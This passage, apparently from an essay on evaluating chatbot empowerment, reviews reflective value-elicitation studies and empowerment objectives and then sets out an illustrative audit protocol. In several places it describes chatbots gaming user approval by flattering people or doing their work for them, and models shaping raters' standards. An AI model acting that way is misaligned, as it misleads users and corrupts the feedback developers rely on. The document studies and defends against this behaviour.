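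With reflection, the predictions had a balanced accuracy of 68%, compared with 59% for a similar system without the reflective steps and 50% for guessing. In a second study, nine people judged what a self-driving car should do in moral dilemmas, and the two systems reached 65% and 53%, respectively. The "9–12% improvement" in the paper's abstract therefore means percentage points. The second gain is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 4 to 27 points. A simple neural network trained on 30 of each person's verdicts did better than either system, at 79%.

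Participants labelled the test examples after the dialogue, and some told interviewers that the model's suggestions had changed their idea of respect. Part of the gain may therefore come from people adopting standards the model had just discussed with them. That would be a serious problem if the chatbot users are rating also led the reflection, so a separate system with fixed questions would be safer.

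In the studies, participants used 12 different features to judge respect, and only two of them used the same set. A network trained on everyone's combined verdicts was 48% accurate, no better than guessing. A single reward for "respectful" replies might therefore suit very few of the people whose ratings it averages, although people may disagree less about conversations than about apple picking.

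The dialogue took about 16 minutes, far too long for a pop-up. A developer could instead ask one question before the rating, such as "What might you regret about this advice?" This could reduce hasty approval, but it wouldn't correct a false belief. The woman might repeat to herself what the chatbot had told her about her sister and become more certain.

### Testing what people can do alone

Asking users whether they feel empowered can reward a chatbot for doing their work and praising them for it. A developer can check for this by later giving users a similar problem to solve without the chatbot, since earlier flattery wouldn't help them solve it. For example, three weeks after a man asks the chatbot about quitting his job, the developer could describe a stranger with a different salary and different debts, and ask him what that person should find out before resigning. Graders who didn't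 know which version of the chatbot he had used would mark his answer.

The exercise would miss benefits that don't involve learning, such as help with a tax form for someone who may never want to fill in another. Training directly on exercise scores would also teach the model to turn every request into a lesson. The exercise is therefore better suited to an audit, with questions that change often.

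### Empowerment without a questionnaire

Another approach replaces the user's report with a mathematical measure. In information theory, a person's empowerment is the capacity of her actions to affect later states of the world:

empowerment = max I(A; S′)

Here A is her action, S′ is a later state, and I is their mutual information, the amount by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the state. The maximum is over all the ways she could choose her actions. If the woman can call her sister, write, visit or wait, and each leads to a different outcome, her empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If the angry message has already ended the relationship and all four lead to silence, her empowerment is zero, regardless of how she feels.

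Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, proposed training assistants to increase this quantity so that they wouldn't have to guess a person's goal. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, made the idea work in larger settings. They use effective empowerment, which counts the influence of what the person actually does and drops the maximum. Their method learns to predict the future twice, once with the person's latest action and once without it, and rewards the assistant by the difference:

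reward = log P(S′ | s, a) − log P(S′ | s)

where s is the current state and a is the person's action. If an outcome has an 80% chance given what she just did and a 20% chance otherwise, the reward is ln 4, or about 1.4.

Myers and colleagues also prove that high effective empowerment guarantees the person a certain average reward. The proof assumes that she is equally likely to have any goal, that she can eventually reach every state, and that the assistant looks far enough ahead. The guarantee therefore applies to the average over possible goals, not to the goal she has. The tests used a simulated cook in the video game *Overcooked*, with no human participants. In one kitchen, the score was 91 with the new assistant, 69 with a partner that moved at random, and 39 with one that tried to infer the cook's goal.

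Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, adapted the idea to programming assistants. They reason that people exert little influence when they type what anyone could have predicted, so an assistant should write the predictable part and stop where a decision begins. From a random point in an existing program, their method takes the longest continuation that satisfies

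−log₂ P(continuation | program so far) < η

and trains the assistant to suggest exactly that much. The limit η sets how surprising a suggestion may be. At η = 4, its probability must be above 1 in 16.

Eighteen people tried an assistant trained this way and an untrained one whose suggestions had a length limit, and 78% preferred the trained assistant. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% for the other. It also interrupted them less, making about 208 suggestions per person instead of 333. The method needs no ratings, so users' approval can't corrupt its training signal. But participants worked without an assistant only before they tried the two, so the study can't show whether they became better or worse programmers. Another limitation is that the programs in the training data were a language model's attempts at competition problems.

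Predictable text can also be important. A furious person may be very likely to type "thief" next, and an assistant trained on this rule would finish the sentence for her.

The measure itself has deeper problems:

- **Options aren't goals.** Myers and colleagues point out that having a child leaves a family with fewer places to go on holiday, and an assistant shouldn't discourage them for that reason. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) makes the related objection that the standard measure has no clear link to the ability to attain goals.
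- **Firm decisions count as weakness.** Effective empowerment can't exceed the uncertainty about what the person will do. If the woman has definitely decided to call her sister, it is zero.
- **Beliefs are missing.** Someone can have great influence over events while being wrong about what she is causing.
- **Other people can lose.** Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, trained assistants to empower one simulated person in grid worlds where boxes could block the way. Depending on the conditions, a bystander lost influence in 27% to 96% of the worlds, compared with a reference assistant.

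The last problem has a possible remedy. *A Fair Objective* proposes optimising a fair aggregate of power across people and over time, which would at least include the sister. Yang and colleagues found that more capable assistants weren't consistently worse for bystanders and that the objective made a large difference. But this work uses small artificial worlds, where a program can observe every action and its result. A chatbot rarely learns what a user did next, so for personal advice the measure is mainly useful for thinking about what a survey leaves out.

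### An illustrative protocol

The following protocol combines several of these safeguards for the survey question "Did this conversation leave you feeling respected and more able to decide for yourself?" It is an untested illustration, and its thresholds are judgement calls.

**Sampling.** The developer randomly assigns users to the current chatbot or one of two candidates, and draws the survey sample before any conversation starts. Half the sample gets a choice survey, which helps decide between versions, and the other half gets the audit. Getting 6,300 answers per version for each survey takes 126,000 invitations at a 30% response rate. Random codes link each person's answers without using names.

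Two questions, asked at different times, replace the original one. People answer "Did the assistant take your own reasons seriously?" at the end of the conversation, when they remember how it treated them. Three weeks later, they answer "Did it help you make your own decision?" The audit, also done after three weeks, covers what people decided, whether they would decide the same way again, and what they wish they had known. Some audit respondents do the exercise without the chatbot.

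The developer does not use survey answers to reward individual replies. It trains the candidate versions on other rewards, with minimum levels for accuracy and safety, and varies only the weights on those rewards. It then compares each candidate with the current version. The invented results below are in standard deviations, with 95% intervals for the audit.

| Change from the current version | Candidate A | Candidate B |
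|---|---|---|
| Choice survey, decision question | +0.12 | +0.06 |
| Audit survey | +0.01 (−0.03 to 0.04) | +0.05 (0.01 to 0.09) |
| Exercise without the chatbot | −0.08 | +0.02 |

Candidate A has the better choice score, but it triggers the alarm because the upper end of its audit interval is below 0.06, half of its gain on the choice survey. Candidate B passes, so before releasing it, the developer reads a sample of its conversations with people in crisis, because there are too few such people to affect any of these averages.

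Under the **stopping rule**, the developer rejects a candidate if the audit alarm goes off, accuracy or safety falls below its minimum, the audit score drops clearly among people who asked about health or relationships, or the response rate differs from the current version's by more than two percentage points. If both candidates fail, the developer keeps the current version. The developer may not keep adjusting a failed candidate until it passes the same audit, and must write new audit questions before trying again. After four rounds, the developer stops all selection by survey until long interviews with a new random sample confirm that people with high scores can explain what they decided and why.
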